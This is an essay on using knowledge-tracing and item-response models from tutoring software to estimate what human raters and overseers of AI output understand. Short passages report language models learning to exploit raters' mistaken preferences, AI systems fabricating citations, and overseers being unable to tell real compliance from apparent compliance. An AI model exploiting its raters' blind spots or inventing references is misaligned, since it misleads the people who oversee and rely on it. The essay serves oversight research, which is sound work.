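# Modelling what human overseers understand when they evaluate AI: methods from knowledge tracing and cognitive tutors

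## Human judgement of AI output and the question of what the judge understands

Developers of AI systems rely on people to compare answers, score them, check code and approve reports. The developers use these verdicts to train the systems and to decide which ones are safe to release. The quality of the verdicts depends on what the judges know, but developers rarely measure that knowledge skill by skill. Schools have a similar problem with students, and since the early 1990s designers of tutoring software have handled it with statistical models that estimate, after every answer, which skills a student has. In principle, the same kind of model could use a person's verdicts on AI output to estimate what that person understands.

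In what follows, a *rater* is a person who scores, labels or compares AI outputs, and an *overseer* is anyone whose judgement determines whether others accept, correct or reward what an AI system does. Overseers include raters, but also people such as a radiologist who can overrule a diagnostic program.

### Where people judge AI

The largest single use of raters is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training language models on human preferences. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard version. Developers take a model that has learned to predict text and train it further on good answers that people wrote. Raters then see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, which is much easier than writing an ideal answer. To these picks the developers fit a second model, the reward model, which gives every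 answer a number r. The fit assumes that a rater's choice between answers A and B depends only on the gap between their numbers:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Raters should pick A about 88% of the time when its score is 2 points higher than the other answer's, and half the time when the scores are equal. In the last stage, which no longer involves the raters, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to earn higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. If the raters shared a mistaken habit, such as preferring confident answers to correct ones, the reward model has learned to reward it, and the language model can learn to exploit it.

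In one of the survey's examples, from a public collection of ratings called PRISM, a user asked who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, who held the office, and added that political positions change and that the user should check recent sources. The rater preferred the Ramaphosa answer. The training data contain the same label whether the rater knew who the president was or, as may also have happened, had no idea and liked the longer, more careful reply.

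Liu and colleagues write that annotators differ in "expertise, attention, values, and consistency". A common remedy is to multiply the gap in the formula by a number β for each rater, with a high β for someone whose picks follow the reward closely. At β = 1 a gap of 2 gives the 88% above; at β = 0.25 it gives 62%. A single β is inadequate, according to the survey, because the same person can be very reliable on some kinds of prompt and much less so on others. A low β could also reflect ignorance, boredom, or firm tastes that other raters don't share.

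Developers also use ratings to evaluate finished models, often through the same paired comparisons, which they turn into rankings. A growing share of human judgement goes into reviewing the work of AI agents, which carry out tasks with many steps, such as changing a large program. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers who use agents, observes that researchers regard reviewing outputs as key to overseeing any AI system but still know little about how people do it. Most of the literature is conceptual or relies on controlled experiments with artificial checking tasks.

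Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as people deliberately monitoring a system and intervening to make harm less likely or less severe. In their account, whether overseers catch errors depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is of identifying them, and how well the available interventions work. The EU AI Act requires organisations that deploy high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" (European Commission, *Article 26*). Under a 2026 amendment, this duty will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

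Managers usually check a rater's competence with *gold items*, which are test items with trusted answers mixed in with ordinary work. If the rater's verdict differs from the trusted answer, the manager has caught an error. This requires someone who can supply the trusted answer. Such answers are scarce in *scalable oversight*, the problem of supervising AI on work that people cannot reliably check unaided, where checking the overseer would be most useful. A partial solution is to plant a known error in sound work, because the person who planted it knows it is there even if nobody could vouch for the whole. Planted errors may be easier to spot than the ones AI systems make on their own.

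### One approval, four possible sources

An overseer's judgement of AI output depends on at least four things: what they know, what they pay attention to, what they believe the AI did, and what they value. These are hard for an observer to tell apart, as the following case shows.

A consulting firm has an AI system write a report on machine learning with small data sets. The reference list includes a paper called "Efficient few-shot learning with EFL", with five authors, a year and a link. The link opens a different paper by different people. The AI fabricated the reference. A reviewer at the firm approves the report.

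Errors like this have appeared in published reports and papers. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) covers a health-care report for a Canadian province that cited fake studies under the names of real researchers. *A report on the benefits of AI* (Moon, 2026) describes a KPMG paper full of AI hallucinations, meaning fluent text with false content. The EFL reference comes from a paper that expert reviewers passed. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) examines 100 fabricated citations in 53 papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference where three to five experts review each paper. GPTZero, a company that makes detection tools, had found the citations by scanning 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers.

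Our reviewer may have lacked a piece of *knowledge*. Some people do not know that language models invent references. Others know this but think a working link proves that a reference is real. They lack one specific rule, which is to compare the title and authors on the linked page with those in the reference list. Even an authority on machine learning could lack it. By Ansari's coding, 29 of the 100 citations had a mismatched identifier of this sort as a secondary feature, and another 4 had it as their main feature.

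The reviewer may also have known the rule but not opened the link. This is a failure of attention, and some of the NeurIPS cases are hard to explain without it. One of the fabricated references listed its author as "Firstname Lastname", which anyone could see is wrong without expertise. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes the general pattern as rubber-stamping, in which a person must approve every output and does so routinely, and argues that such a step provides no oversight.

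A third reviewer, equally knowledgeable and alert, *believes* that the AI looked up each reference in a library database before listing it, perhaps because the AI's covering note included that claim. This reviewer therefore sees no point in opening sixty links and spends the time on the report's argument. People form such beliefs on thin evidence. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) reports an experiment in which ten volunteers read pairs of AI sessions and tried to tell from the text alone whether the AI had followed its instructions or only appeared to. Their majority vote identified none of the 15 compliant responses correctly, and their agreement was slight (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The sample was small and the task deliberately hard, but the result fits the worry that an overseer who sees only the finished text has little evidence of how the AI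 produced it. Researchers have formalised such beliefs as belief models.

The last possibility is that the reviewer opened the link, saw the mismatch and approved the report anyway. The recommendations stand without that reference, the client is waiting, and this reviewer does not *value* bibliographic accuracy enough to delay the report. Ansari argues at length against the "harmless error" view, because citations carry evidence and later researchers will waste time looking for papers nobody wrote. Clients can also disagree with the reviewer, as when Deloitte Australia had to refund 98,000 Australian dollars over fabricated citations in a government report.

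Ansari's data cannot show which of these explains the NeurIPS cases, because they consist of citations and include no observations of reviewers at work. The paper at one point treats the episode as a sign that specialists in language models cannot reliably detect fabrications, which is a claim about ability, but elsewhere concludes that checking citations is not part of a reviewer's normal workflow, which is a claim about attention. The shortcuts it attributes to reviewers (a plausible title, a working link, a familiar name) are a reasonable inference from the kinds of fabrication that got through, but one person did all the coding.

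The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. Teaching reviewers to compare titles helps only those who did not know to do it. More time or a smaller workload helps those who were inattentive. A log of what the AI searched would correct the false belief but would not help the other reviewers. If the problem is values, the firm has to decide what its standards are.

Follow-up tests could separate the four kinds of reviewer. In the first test, the reviewer gets only the EFL reference and ten minutes to decide whether it is genuine. Someone who lacks the rule will probably pass it again, while the other three should catch it. In the second, the reviewer gets a similar report with a log showing that the AI ran no searches, which gives the one who wrongly believed the AI had already checked a reason to check. Asking reviewers directly what they noticed may identify the one who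 saw the problem and did not mind, if that reviewer answers honestly. These tests take time, and each changes what it measures, because a person who receives one suspicious reference on its own will pay more attention to it than before. Real cases also mix the causes, since believing that the AI has already checked is one of the most common reasons to stop paying attention.

### What right and wrong verdicts prove

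When errors are rare, even many correct verdicts do not establish that a reviewer is competent. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) put the rate of fabricated references in 50 recent surveys of language-model research at about 0.14%. (Its first version reported 17%, an artefact of how the software extracted and classified citations.) At 0.14%, a reviewer who declares every reference genuine without checking any is right about 99.86% of the time.

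Such a record reveals little about a reviewer, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that half of a firm's reviewers check every reference and half check none. The checkers catch 90% of fabricated references and wrongly reject 5% of genuine ones, while the others approve everything. If a reviewer the manager knows nothing about correctly approves a genuine reference, the chance that this reviewer is a checker falls from 50% to 49%, because only checkers ever reject a genuine reference. If the manager then plants a fabricated reference as a gold item, the chance drops to 9% if the reviewer approves it and rises to 100% if the reviewer rejects it. Nearly all the information about the reviewer comes from the item with the error, and such items are rare in ordinary work.

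Even planted items show only whether people check the AI's output, not why they reach a wrong verdict. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 experiment in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. Presumably some of them knew enough to judge the same cases correctly alone but were swayed by the AI. The book recommends that overseers train on cases known to be wrong, which are in effect gold items.

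Careful checking can also cause mistakes. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports a search for hallucinated references in the computing education literature. Many references that first seemed suspicious turned out to be database mismatches, legitimate variants or ordinary human errors. A reviewer who knows what fabrications look like will sometimes reject a genuine reference that a novice would accept, so the novice scores higher on that item.

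Reviewers cannot catch some errors through knowledge alone, however much they know. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026), which found 38 references to non-existent papers in the 2025 proceedings of four conferences, states that reviewers cannot reliably detect such references by inspection alone. They have to look the paper up. If a firm gives its reviewers a printout and no time to search, the errors they miss reflect their working conditions more than the reviewers themselves.

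### From students to overseers

Tutoring software has long dealt with part of this. A student can get an algebra problem right by luck or wrong through carelessness, so the software has to decide from a series of answers whether the student needs more practice. To do this, it keeps a *learner model*, which *Problems with Large Language Models for Learner Modelling* (Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes as a structured representation of a student's knowledge, skills, misconceptions, progress or feelings. *Knowledge tracing* methods update the knowledge part of this model after each answer. The classic form includes a probability that the student answers correctly by luck, called guess, and a probability that the student makes a careless error, called slip.

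The methods used to estimate what a student knows might also work for an overseer. Each AI output that the overseer judges corresponds to a problem, each verdict to an answer, and each check, such as comparing the linked page with the reference, to a skill that the overseer has or lacks. From verdicts on many outputs, some with planted errors, a model might estimate which checks a given person can carry out, and therefore which of their approvals to trust.

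Overseeing AI also differs from solving tutoring problems in several ways. A tutoring program has the correct answers to its problems, while an overseer of advanced AI may be judging work for which nobody knows the correct answer. The overseer may also have to guess what the AI did out of view, which a student solving an equation does not. Values hardly matter in algebra, but two well-informed raters can want different things from the same answer without either being mistaken about what they want. A learner model that ignored these differences would record a disagreement about values, or a false belief about the AI, as a missing skill. Using one on overseers therefore requires either holding attention, beliefs and values constant while testing knowledge, or measuring each separately.

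## How knowledge tracing infers what a learner knows

Before a program can estimate which skills a student has, someone has to list the skills. A research group at Carnegie Mellon University began doing this for programming and mathematics in the early 1980s and named the resulting software cognitive tutors. Researchers developed the statistical methods in the rest of this section alongside these tutors.

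### Inside a cognitive tutor

A cognitive tutor contains a set of *production rules*, if-then statements that link a goal and a situation to an action. *Modeling Student Knowledge* (Corbett, McLaughlin and Scarpinatto, 2000) gives an example from algebra: if the goal is to solve for X and the equation has the form aX = b, then divide both sides by a. Together the rules form a program that can solve every exercise the student gets, in the ways students do. *Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor* (Corbett and Anderson, 1992) reports that the group's tutor for the programming language Lisp had several hundred rules. One of its early exercises was to extract c from the list (c d e). The student does this in two steps, first entering the function that returns the first element of a list and then typing the list.

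The tutor uses its rules to follow the student's work step by step, which the group calls *model tracing*. When a student picks a worksheet cell and types an expression, the software looks up the goal attached to that cell and runs its rules to generate the actions that are correct at that point. If the entry matches one of them, the software accepts it and credits the student with the corresponding rule. Otherwise it flags an error. Students can therefore take any of several correct routes through a problem. The software generally does not try to identify the misconception that caused an entry it does not recognise.

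Knowledge tracing uses the record of rules and outcomes from model tracing to estimate the probability that the student has learned each rule. Each section of the course introduces a few rules, and the student keeps getting exercises on them, with no separate test, until every estimate reaches 0.95, the tutor's criterion for mastery. In Corbett and Anderson's study, 25 students worked through 40 required exercises and then needed between 1 and 49 more, 23 on average.

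Researchers now usually speak of *knowledge components* instead of production rules. A knowledge component is one skill or fact that several tasks draw on. *When is Deep Learning the Best Approach to Knowledge Tracing?* (Gervet, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of the exercise 3 + 4, which a course designer might tag with "single-digit addition". For a reviewer of AI-written reports, one component might be comparing the title on a linked page with the title in the reference list.

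Model tracing is harder to apply to overseers than knowledge tracing is. An algebra student leaves evidence at every step, but a reviewer who approves a report with sixty references leaves only a verdict, which doesn't show how many of the references they checked. Software could log some steps, such as which links the reviewer opened, but reading and comparing leave few traces. Model tracing would also require rules for competent review, which nobody has written for most kinds of AI output.

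Even in programming, the group found that a student could apply a rule correctly without understanding it. Lisp lists can contain other lists, which confuses beginners. The early exercises use only flat lists, so students can solve them with the everyday idea of a list and run into trouble when nested lists appear. Corbett and Anderson concede that they can track how students manipulate symbols in particular contexts but cannot directly track what students understand about what they are doing. Similarly, a reviewer who rejects every reference with a dead link would do well on planted errors with dead links but would still pass the fabricated EFL reference, whose link works.

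### The Bayesian update

The classic method, *Bayesian knowledge tracing* (BKT), treats each component as either learned or unlearned for a given student. It has four parameters per component:

- Initial knowledge (L₀) is the probability that the student had learned the component before the first exercise that uses it.
- Learning (T) is the probability that a student who has not yet learned it does so at each opportunity to use it.
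- Guess (G) is the probability of a right answer from a student who has not learned it.
- Slip (S) is the probability of a wrong answer from a student who has.

Let L be the current estimate that the student has learned the component. After a right answer, the new estimate is

L′ = L(1 − S) / [L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G]

and after a wrong answer it is

L′ = LS / [LS + (1 − L)(1 − G)]

Both formulas are Bayes' theorem. In the formula for a right answer, L(1 − S) is the probability that the student has the skill and does not slip, and (1 − L)G is the probability that the student lacks the skill and guesses correctly. L′ is the share of right answers that come from students with the skill. The program then allows for the chance that the student learned something from the exercise itself:

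L(next) = L′ + (1 − L′)T

T is the same after right and wrong answers, and the classic model has no forgetting, so a student never moves from learned back to unlearned. The program can also predict the next answer:

P(right) = L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G

Corbett and colleagues fit the four parameters in advance to the records of a representative group of students who had worked through the same curriculum. They then adjust the parameters for each student with four weights, one for each type of parameter, which depend on how many errors the student makes in the required exercises. The program converts a probability to odds, multiplies by the weight and converts back. For example, a learning probability of 0.20 has odds of 0.25, so a weight of 2 gives odds of 0.5 and a probability of 0.33. To do this for its reviewers, a firm would need a group of earlier reviewers whose verdicts it could score.

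*Identifiability* (Beck and Chang, 2007) lists several things besides luck and carelessness that affect the guess and slip parameters, including partial knowledge, a weaker version of the correct rule, and scoring mistakes. One program in the paper listens to children reading aloud, and its speech recogniser often scores misread words as correct. A typical guess parameter for that program is about 0.53. Any errors in a firm's trusted answers would likewise affect its reviewers' guess and slip parameters. Lapses of attention would too, which is one reason some later models let guess and slip vary with the circumstances of each answer.

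### What one verdict is worth

Suppose a firm wants to know whether a reviewer can recognise a reference that links to a different paper. It starts with an estimated probability of 0.4 that the reviewer can, and assumes a slip probability of 0.1. The reviewer then gets one item right.

If the reviewer had to write down what was wrong with the reference, someone without the skill would seldom succeed, so the guess probability might be 0.1. The estimate rises to

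0.4 × 0.9 / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.86

If the reviewer only had to accept or reject, and someone without the skill would in effect toss a coin, the guess probability is 0.5 and the estimate rises to

0.4 × 0.9 / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.55

A right answer multiplies the odds that the reviewer has the skill by (1 − S)/G, and a wrong answer multiplies them by S/(1 − G), where S is the slip rate and G is the guess rate. For written explanations, with S and G both at 0.1, these factors are 9 and 1/9, so one wrong answer cancels one right answer. For accept-or-reject verdicts, with G at 0.5 and the same S, they are 1.8 and 1/5, so one wrong answer cancels almost three right answers.

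If we ignore learning, the reviewer who writes explanations passes the tutors' 0.95 criterion after two right answers in a row, with an estimate of 0.98. With accept-or-reject verdicts, the reviewer needs six, and the estimates after each answer are 0.55, 0.68, 0.80, 0.87, 0.93 and 0.96. At a slip rate of 0.1, only 53% of reviewers who have the skill would get all six right, and the rest would need more items. To test twenty such skills, the firm needs at least 120 items per reviewer with verdicts, or 40 with explanations.

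Most of the human judgement used to train AI systems is binary, and binary verdicts provide little information about the judge. A rater who chooses between two answers at random will be right half the time. That guess rate is much higher than the cognitive tutors were built for. According to Beck and Chang, the software that fits the tutors' parameters caps the guess rate at 0.3.

One remedy is to ask for a more specific answer. If the firm plants one fabricated reference in a list of sixty and has the reviewer point to it, a random pick succeeds one time in sixty. A single right answer then raises the estimate from 0.4 to 0.97. A reviewer without the skill might beat chance by picking the reference that looks strangest, but the guess rate would have to exceed about 0.03 before one right answer left the estimate below 0.95.

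### Item response theory, Performance Factors Analysis and Deep Knowledge Tracing

*Item response theory* (IRT) comes from the design of examinations. It replaces BKT's learned and unlearned states with a continuous scale of ability. Deonovic, Yudelson and colleagues (2018), in *Learning meets Assessment*, give a general form with four parameters for each item:

P(right) = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

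Here θ is the person's ability and b is the item's difficulty. The discrimination parameter a sets how steeply the chance of a right answer rises with ability. The floor c is the success rate of someone with very low ability, and the ceiling d is below 1 if even the most able people sometimes make mistakes. With c = 0, d = 1 and a = 1, this becomes the Rasch model, in which only the gap between ability and difficulty matters. Developers use the same curve to fit reward models, with two competing answers in place of a person and an item. Psychometricians have extended the Rasch model to raters by adding terms such as severity.

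Item response theory assumes that the chance of success rises with ability and that, for a person of given ability, the answer to one item is independent of the answer to another. The standard versions also assume that ability stays fixed during the test. The theory's models estimate each person's ability and each item's difficulty on a common scale, so people who judged different items can be compared. Classic Bayesian knowledge tracing has no parameter for item difficulty.

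The single score does not show which skills a person has. A reviewer who is excellent at checking references and hopeless at checking statistics may get the same θ as one who is mediocre at both. Multidimensional versions estimate several abilities, but in the usual form a high ability in one skill makes up for a low ability in another. This form poorly describes tasks where every check matters, since skill with references does not help a reviewer find a wrong standard deviation. Psychometricians have also defined versions in which one ability does not make up for another.

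IRT also shows that yes-or-no verdicts are weak evidence of ability. When a person's ability equals the item's difficulty, the chance of success under the Rasch model changes by 0.25 per unit of ability. With a floor of 0.5 and a ceiling of 0.9, it changes by 0.10. Fisher information measures how precisely answers can estimate θ, and about five answers with this floor and ceiling provide as much of it as one answer to a Rasch item.

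*Performance Factors Analysis* (PFA) counts past answers. Pavlik, Cen and Koedinger (2009), in *Performance factors analysis*, proposed it partly because researchers had not used knowledge tracing for single actions that require several skills. Gervet and colleagues write its prediction as a logistic function of a sum over the components that an item involves:

P(right) = σ(Σ [β + γ × (past right answers) + ρ × (past wrong answers)])

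where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). Each component has its own easiness β and its own weights γ and ρ. With β = −0.5, γ = 0.3 and ρ = 0.1, a student who has four right answers and two wrong ones on a component has a 71% chance on the next item.

The sum doesn't depend on the order of the answers, so four right and two wrong give 71% whether the wrong ones come first or last. In BKT, order matters a lot. With the accept-or-reject parameters above and a learning probability of 0.1, the final estimate is 0.81 if the wrong answers come first and 0.43 if they come last. For a reviewer whose last two verdicts were wrong, the difference could determine whether anyone rechecks the next approval.

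As the University of Pennsylvania's *Knowledge Inference* course slides point out, PFA estimates the probability of a right answer the next time the skill comes up, not whether the person has the skill. *Beyond Accuracy* calls PFA's parameter estimates ambiguous and confounded, although the model often predicts better than a simpler relative, the Additive Factors Model. The estimates are probably ambiguous because past right answers are both practice, which may improve the student, and evidence that the student was good to begin with, so a large γ could reflect either.

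*Deep Knowledge Tracing* (DKT) drops the hand-written structure altogether and uses a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a list of numbers forward from each step to the next. In Gervet and colleagues' description, a course with 1,000 questions needs an input with 2,000 positions, one for each question answered right and one for each question answered wrong. At every step a single position is 1 and the rest are 0. The network combines this input u with its previous state h:

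h(t) = tanh(W₁u(t) + W₂h(t−1) + b)

and from the new state it computes a predicted probability of success for every question in the course. (The working version has a more elaborate memory cell that retains information for longer.) Training sets all the weights so that the predictions fit the answers in the data.

DKT needs no list of skills and can learn patterns that no designer thought of, such as one kind of exercise helping with another, but nothing in h corresponds to a skill. *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model* (2026) states that deep models predict substantially more accurately but offer no mechanistic interpretation of the learner's state, while BKT's parameters can be interpreted directly and BKT is still used in production.

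Gervet and colleagues recommend a black-box model where accuracy matters and an interpretable model for improving the course. A similar division seems reasonable for overseers. A black-box model is enough if a company wants to predict whether a particular verdict is likely to be right. The company needs an estimate of the overseer's skills if it wants to decide what to teach the overseer, or to guess how the overseer will handle a new kind of error. A network trained on past verdicts offers little basis for that guess.

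All the interpretable models require someone to specify which skills each item draws on. Deonovic and colleagues note that this assignment happens outside the BKT model and may be arbitrary. *Supercharging BKT with Multidimensional Generalizable IRT and Skill Discovery* presents a model that infers the skills from the data instead. In synthetic experiments it partially recovered the true assignment, and on one real data set it matched BKT with expert-provided skills while using fewer of them. Inferring skills from data would be useful for AI outputs, for which no curriculum exists, although an expert would still have to work out what the discovered skills are.

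### How BKT and IRT are related

Deonovic and colleagues show that item response theory (IRT) is the long-run result of a modified form of Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT). The two models are therefore related, even though BKT follows a person through time and IRT describes a group at one moment.

The modification is forgetting. Let a person without the skill learn it with probability T at each step, and let a person with the skill lose it with probability F. After many steps the starting point no longer matters, and the probability of having the skill settles at

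T / (T + F)

If T is 0.2 and F is 0.1, the person has the skill two thirds of the time. Now define θ as the logarithm of T and b as the logarithm of F. The same fraction becomes

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

which is the Rasch curve. Adding guess and slip gives the probability of a right answer:

P(right) = G + (1 − S − G) / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

This is the four-parameter IRT formula with a floor of G, a ceiling of 1 − S and a discrimination of 1. BKT assigns both the learning probability T and the forgetting probability F to the skill, whereas IRT separates people from items. For the two models to match fully, T has to belong to the person and F to the item. Ability then measures how readily a person learns, and difficulty measures how quickly people forget what the item requires.

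Deonovic and colleagues simulated 1,000 people and 100 items, letting the people learn and forget for 2, 5 or 50 steps before the test. With more steps, the share of right answers came closer to the item response theory (IRT) curve.

The result suggests when each model is appropriate, though it doesn't show that human ability is a learning rate. A snapshot with IRT loses little if raters have done the same work for months and their skills have settled, but it averages over the change if they are still learning. It also cannot distinguish someone who learns and forgets quickly from someone who does both slowly, because T = 0.02 and F = 0.01 give the same two thirds as T = 0.2 and F = 0.1. Classic BKT has no such link to IRT because it leaves out forgetting, so everyone eventually learns everything and ends up with the same success rate of 1 − S.

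### The identifiability dispute

BKT's main attraction is that its estimate of knowledge can be interpreted. Beck and Chang argued that this interpretation was much less secure than researchers had thought. They compared three sets of parameters for the same skill, one of them modelled on the program that listens to children reading. The percentages below follow from their parameters.

| | Knowledge model | Guess model | Reading Tutor model |
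|---|---|---|---|
| Initial knowledge | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| Learning | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Guess | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Slip | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Right answers at the start | 53% | 53% | 53% |
| Right answers after ten practices | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Students with the skill after ten practices | 85% | 78% | 65% |

The three models predict the same average performance at every point but give different estimates of how many students have the skill. Beck and Chang report that students need 24 practice opportunities to reach mastery under the Knowledge model and 32 under the Reading Tutor model. (Applying the learning equation directly to the table gives 21 and 29, also a gap of eight.) They concluded that researchers cannot tell which model is right from performance data alone, however much they have, and must also use prior beliefs about learning. Statisticians call a model *identifiable*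 if different parameter values always predict different data, and by this argument BKT was not identifiable.

van de Sande (2013), in *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing Model*, worked out where the ambiguity comes from. Averaged over many students, BKT's predicted success rate at opportunity j is

1 − S − A × (1 − T)^j, where A = (1 − S − G)(1 − L₀)

Guess and initial knowledge affect this curve only through A, so a higher guess rate can exactly offset lower initial knowledge. A is about 0.42 in every column of the table. The averaged curve has only three parameters, so it can't determine all four model parameters.

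Individual students' answers contain more information than the average. Under the Knowledge model nobody guesses, so a student who gets the first item right must have the skill and has a 95% chance of getting the next one right, compared with 15% for a student who gets the first item wrong. Under the Reading Tutor model the chances are 58% and 57%, because almost nobody has the skill yet and the first answer is mostly luck. A few hundred pairs of answers could therefore distinguish the two models. Van de Sande reaches the same conclusion from the update equations, where the guess parameter has a different effect after a right answer than after a wrong one, and recommends fitting BKT to individual sequences by maximum likelihood.

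In *The Misidentified Identifiability Problem of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, Doroudi and Brunskill (2017) went further, using an existing theorem about hidden Markov models, the family that includes BKT, to show that BKT is identifiable under mild conditions on its parameters. They and van de Sande seem clearly right on the mathematical question, because Beck and Chang's example concerns averages, while BKT makes predictions about sequences.

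But the reply does not refute what Beck and Chang found in real data. They fitted BKT to the records of 360 children, mostly aged six to eight, who had read about 1.95 million words with the Reading Tutor. Each of 3,532 distinct words counted as a skill. For 918 of the words, the ordinary fit gave a learning probability of 0.002 or less. By its estimates, a child would need 302 encounters to master "bought", 5,306 for "Rome" and 22,313 for "twist". They used expectation-maximization, a standard way of finding maximum-likelihood estimates, so averaging over students cannot explain these results. Too little data per word may be part of the explanation. Of these three words, "bought" had the most data and "twist" the least, which fits that explanation, but three words are weak evidence.

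Beck and Chang addressed the problem by adding imaginary observations to the real ones. For initial knowledge, they added nine cases of a child who knew the word and six of a child who did not. The estimate for a word therefore stays near 0.6 unless many real observations move it away. The estimates for "bought", "Rome" and "twist" fell to 24, 16 and 15 encounters. How common a word is in English also explained 16% of the variation in estimated initial knowledge, up from 1%.

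Predictions for children whose records were not used in the fitting barely improved, with AUC rising from 0.614 to 0.620. (AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5.) The two versions would have seemed nearly interchangeable on predictive accuracy alone, even though one required 22,313 encounters with the word "twist". A learner model of overseers could have the same defect even if it predicted their verdicts well.

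### Degenerate parameters and the constraints against them

Doroudi and Brunskill argue that researchers had confused identifiability with another problem, which they call semantic model degeneracy. A model has this problem when its best-fitting parameters contradict what they are supposed to mean, which can happen even if those parameters are unique. For example, a guess probability of 0.8 and a slip probability of 0.4 would imply that students answer correctly 80% of the time without the skill but only 60% of the time with it.

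Their explanation is that the model is wrong about how people learn. They generated data from other models of learning, fitted BKT to the data, and found that the parameters could come out degenerate. If students improve gradually, BKT still has only two levels of performance to describe them with, so the "unlearned" level may have to cover students who already know a good deal. The fitted guess rate then rises well above any plausible rate of guessing. More data would only make the estimates of these misleading values more precise. A later paper, *Fairer but Not Fair Enough* (Doroudi and Brunskill, 2019), shows that such false assumptions can also make BKT inequitable between groups of students, and that the simpler practice of requiring a fixed number of right answers in a row can be inequitable too.

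Researchers have mostly responded by restricting parameter values. Baker, Corbett and Aleven (2008), in *More Accurate Student Modeling through Contextual Estimation of Slip and Guess Probabilities*, require both guess and slip to be below 0.5, arguing that larger values make no sense. van de Sande derives a weaker condition, G + S < 1, which holds exactly when a right answer raises the estimate. *StanBKT* (2026), a software package, lets users supply prior beliefs about every parameter but also confines guess and slip to between 0 and 0.5, because priors alone may not prevent degenerate solutions.

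The learning parameter needs a limit too. BKT adds some learning after every answer, so a long run of wrong answers does not bring the estimate down to zero. van de Sande shows that it settles at

(1 − G)T / (1 − S − G)

With a guess rate of 0.5, a slip rate of 0.1 and a learning probability of 0.1, this floor is 0.125. The model would still give a reviewer who got every verdict wrong a one-in-eight chance of having the skill. An estimate that starts below the floor goes up after a wrong answer, for example from 0.05 to 0.11. Shchepakin, Sankaranarayanan and Zimmaro (2024), in *Parametric Constraints for Bayesian Knowledge Tracing from First Principles*, therefore require initial knowledge to be above the floor. The standard fitting algorithm does not enforce this condition, so they wrote one that does, using a penalty that grows without limit as the parameters approach values that break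 it.

Constraints keep the parameter estimates plausible but do not ensure that they are correct. If the model is wrong about learning, the software will still return the best-fitting values within the permitted range, and these may lie at its edge. Better data can sometimes help more. *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model*, which adds forgetting, reports that its parameters can be recovered exactly if researchers design the sequence of inputs, but cannot be determined uniquely from ordinary observational records. This favours planting test items on a planned schedule over relying on verdicts overseers have already given.

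Overseers pose a further difficulty because parameters that would be absurd for students can be true of reviewers. In the earlier example of a firm where half the reviewers check every reference and half approve everything, the checkers' slip rate on genuine references is 0.05 and the others' guess rate is 1. These sum to 1.05, which violates van de Sande's condition even though nothing is wrong with the fit. This is why a correct approval counted slightly against a reviewer at that firm.

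In ordinary work, where perhaps one reference in 700 is fabricated, pooling genuine and fabricated references still leaves the guess rate above 0.99. Software that caps guess at 0.5 would have to fit the verdicts with false values, and would then count each routine approval as evidence of skill. The obvious fix is to give sound and flawed outputs separate guess and slip parameters and to drop the usual constraint for the sound ones. Fabricated references cause no trouble in this example, since their guess rate is 0 and their slip rate is 0.1, but the firm can treat them separately only if it knows which references are fabricated.

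## What studies of tutoring systems show

Researchers have tested learner models in three ways. They have compared the models' predictions with students' next answers, compared the models' estimates of knowledge with scores on a separate test, and compared the achievement of students who used a tutor with that of students who did not. A model can do well on one of these comparisons and badly on another. There is more evidence on predicting next answers than on the other two, and it shows modest gains over simple baselines. The evidence is weakest that the learner model itself makes students learn more, which is the claim that matters most to schools.

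### Predicting the next answer

According to *Extending Deep Knowledge Tracing* (Scruggs, Baker and McLaren, 2019), Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT) dominated the field for two decades, and competing methods produced similar results. In 2015, *Deep Knowledge Tracing* reported that its model, DKT, had an AUC 25% higher than BKT's on two real data sets. Gervet and colleagues review how that gain shrank. One group found that a public data set contained duplicate rows, which inflate accuracy because a model can predict the second copy of an answer from the first, and that DKT's developers had misunderstood the data set's format. Another group found that BKT could match or beat DKT once some of its assumptions were relaxed, for example by letting students forget. A third group found that extensions of item response theory could also match or beat DKT.

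Gervet and colleagues compared models on nine data sets. Logistic regression, using each student's overall ability, each question's difficulty, and counts of past right and wrong answers, predicted best on four. Deep knowledge tracing (DKT) predicted best on the other five. An extended version of Bayesian knowledge tracing did worse than both. Logistic regression tended to do better on data sets of moderate size or with very many answers per student, and DKT on large data sets or where exact timing mattered. A firm with a few dozen reviewers would have little data by these standards, which favours the simpler logistic regression.

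They also found that, on most of the data sets, the experts' list of which skills each question requires added little predictive power. A model can therefore predict well without a sound account of the skills, so its accuracy is weak evidence that the account is right. The best models were also severely biased on some data sets, meaning their probabilities were systematically too high or too low. That would be a problem for any rule that acts when an estimate passes a fixed threshold such as 0.95.

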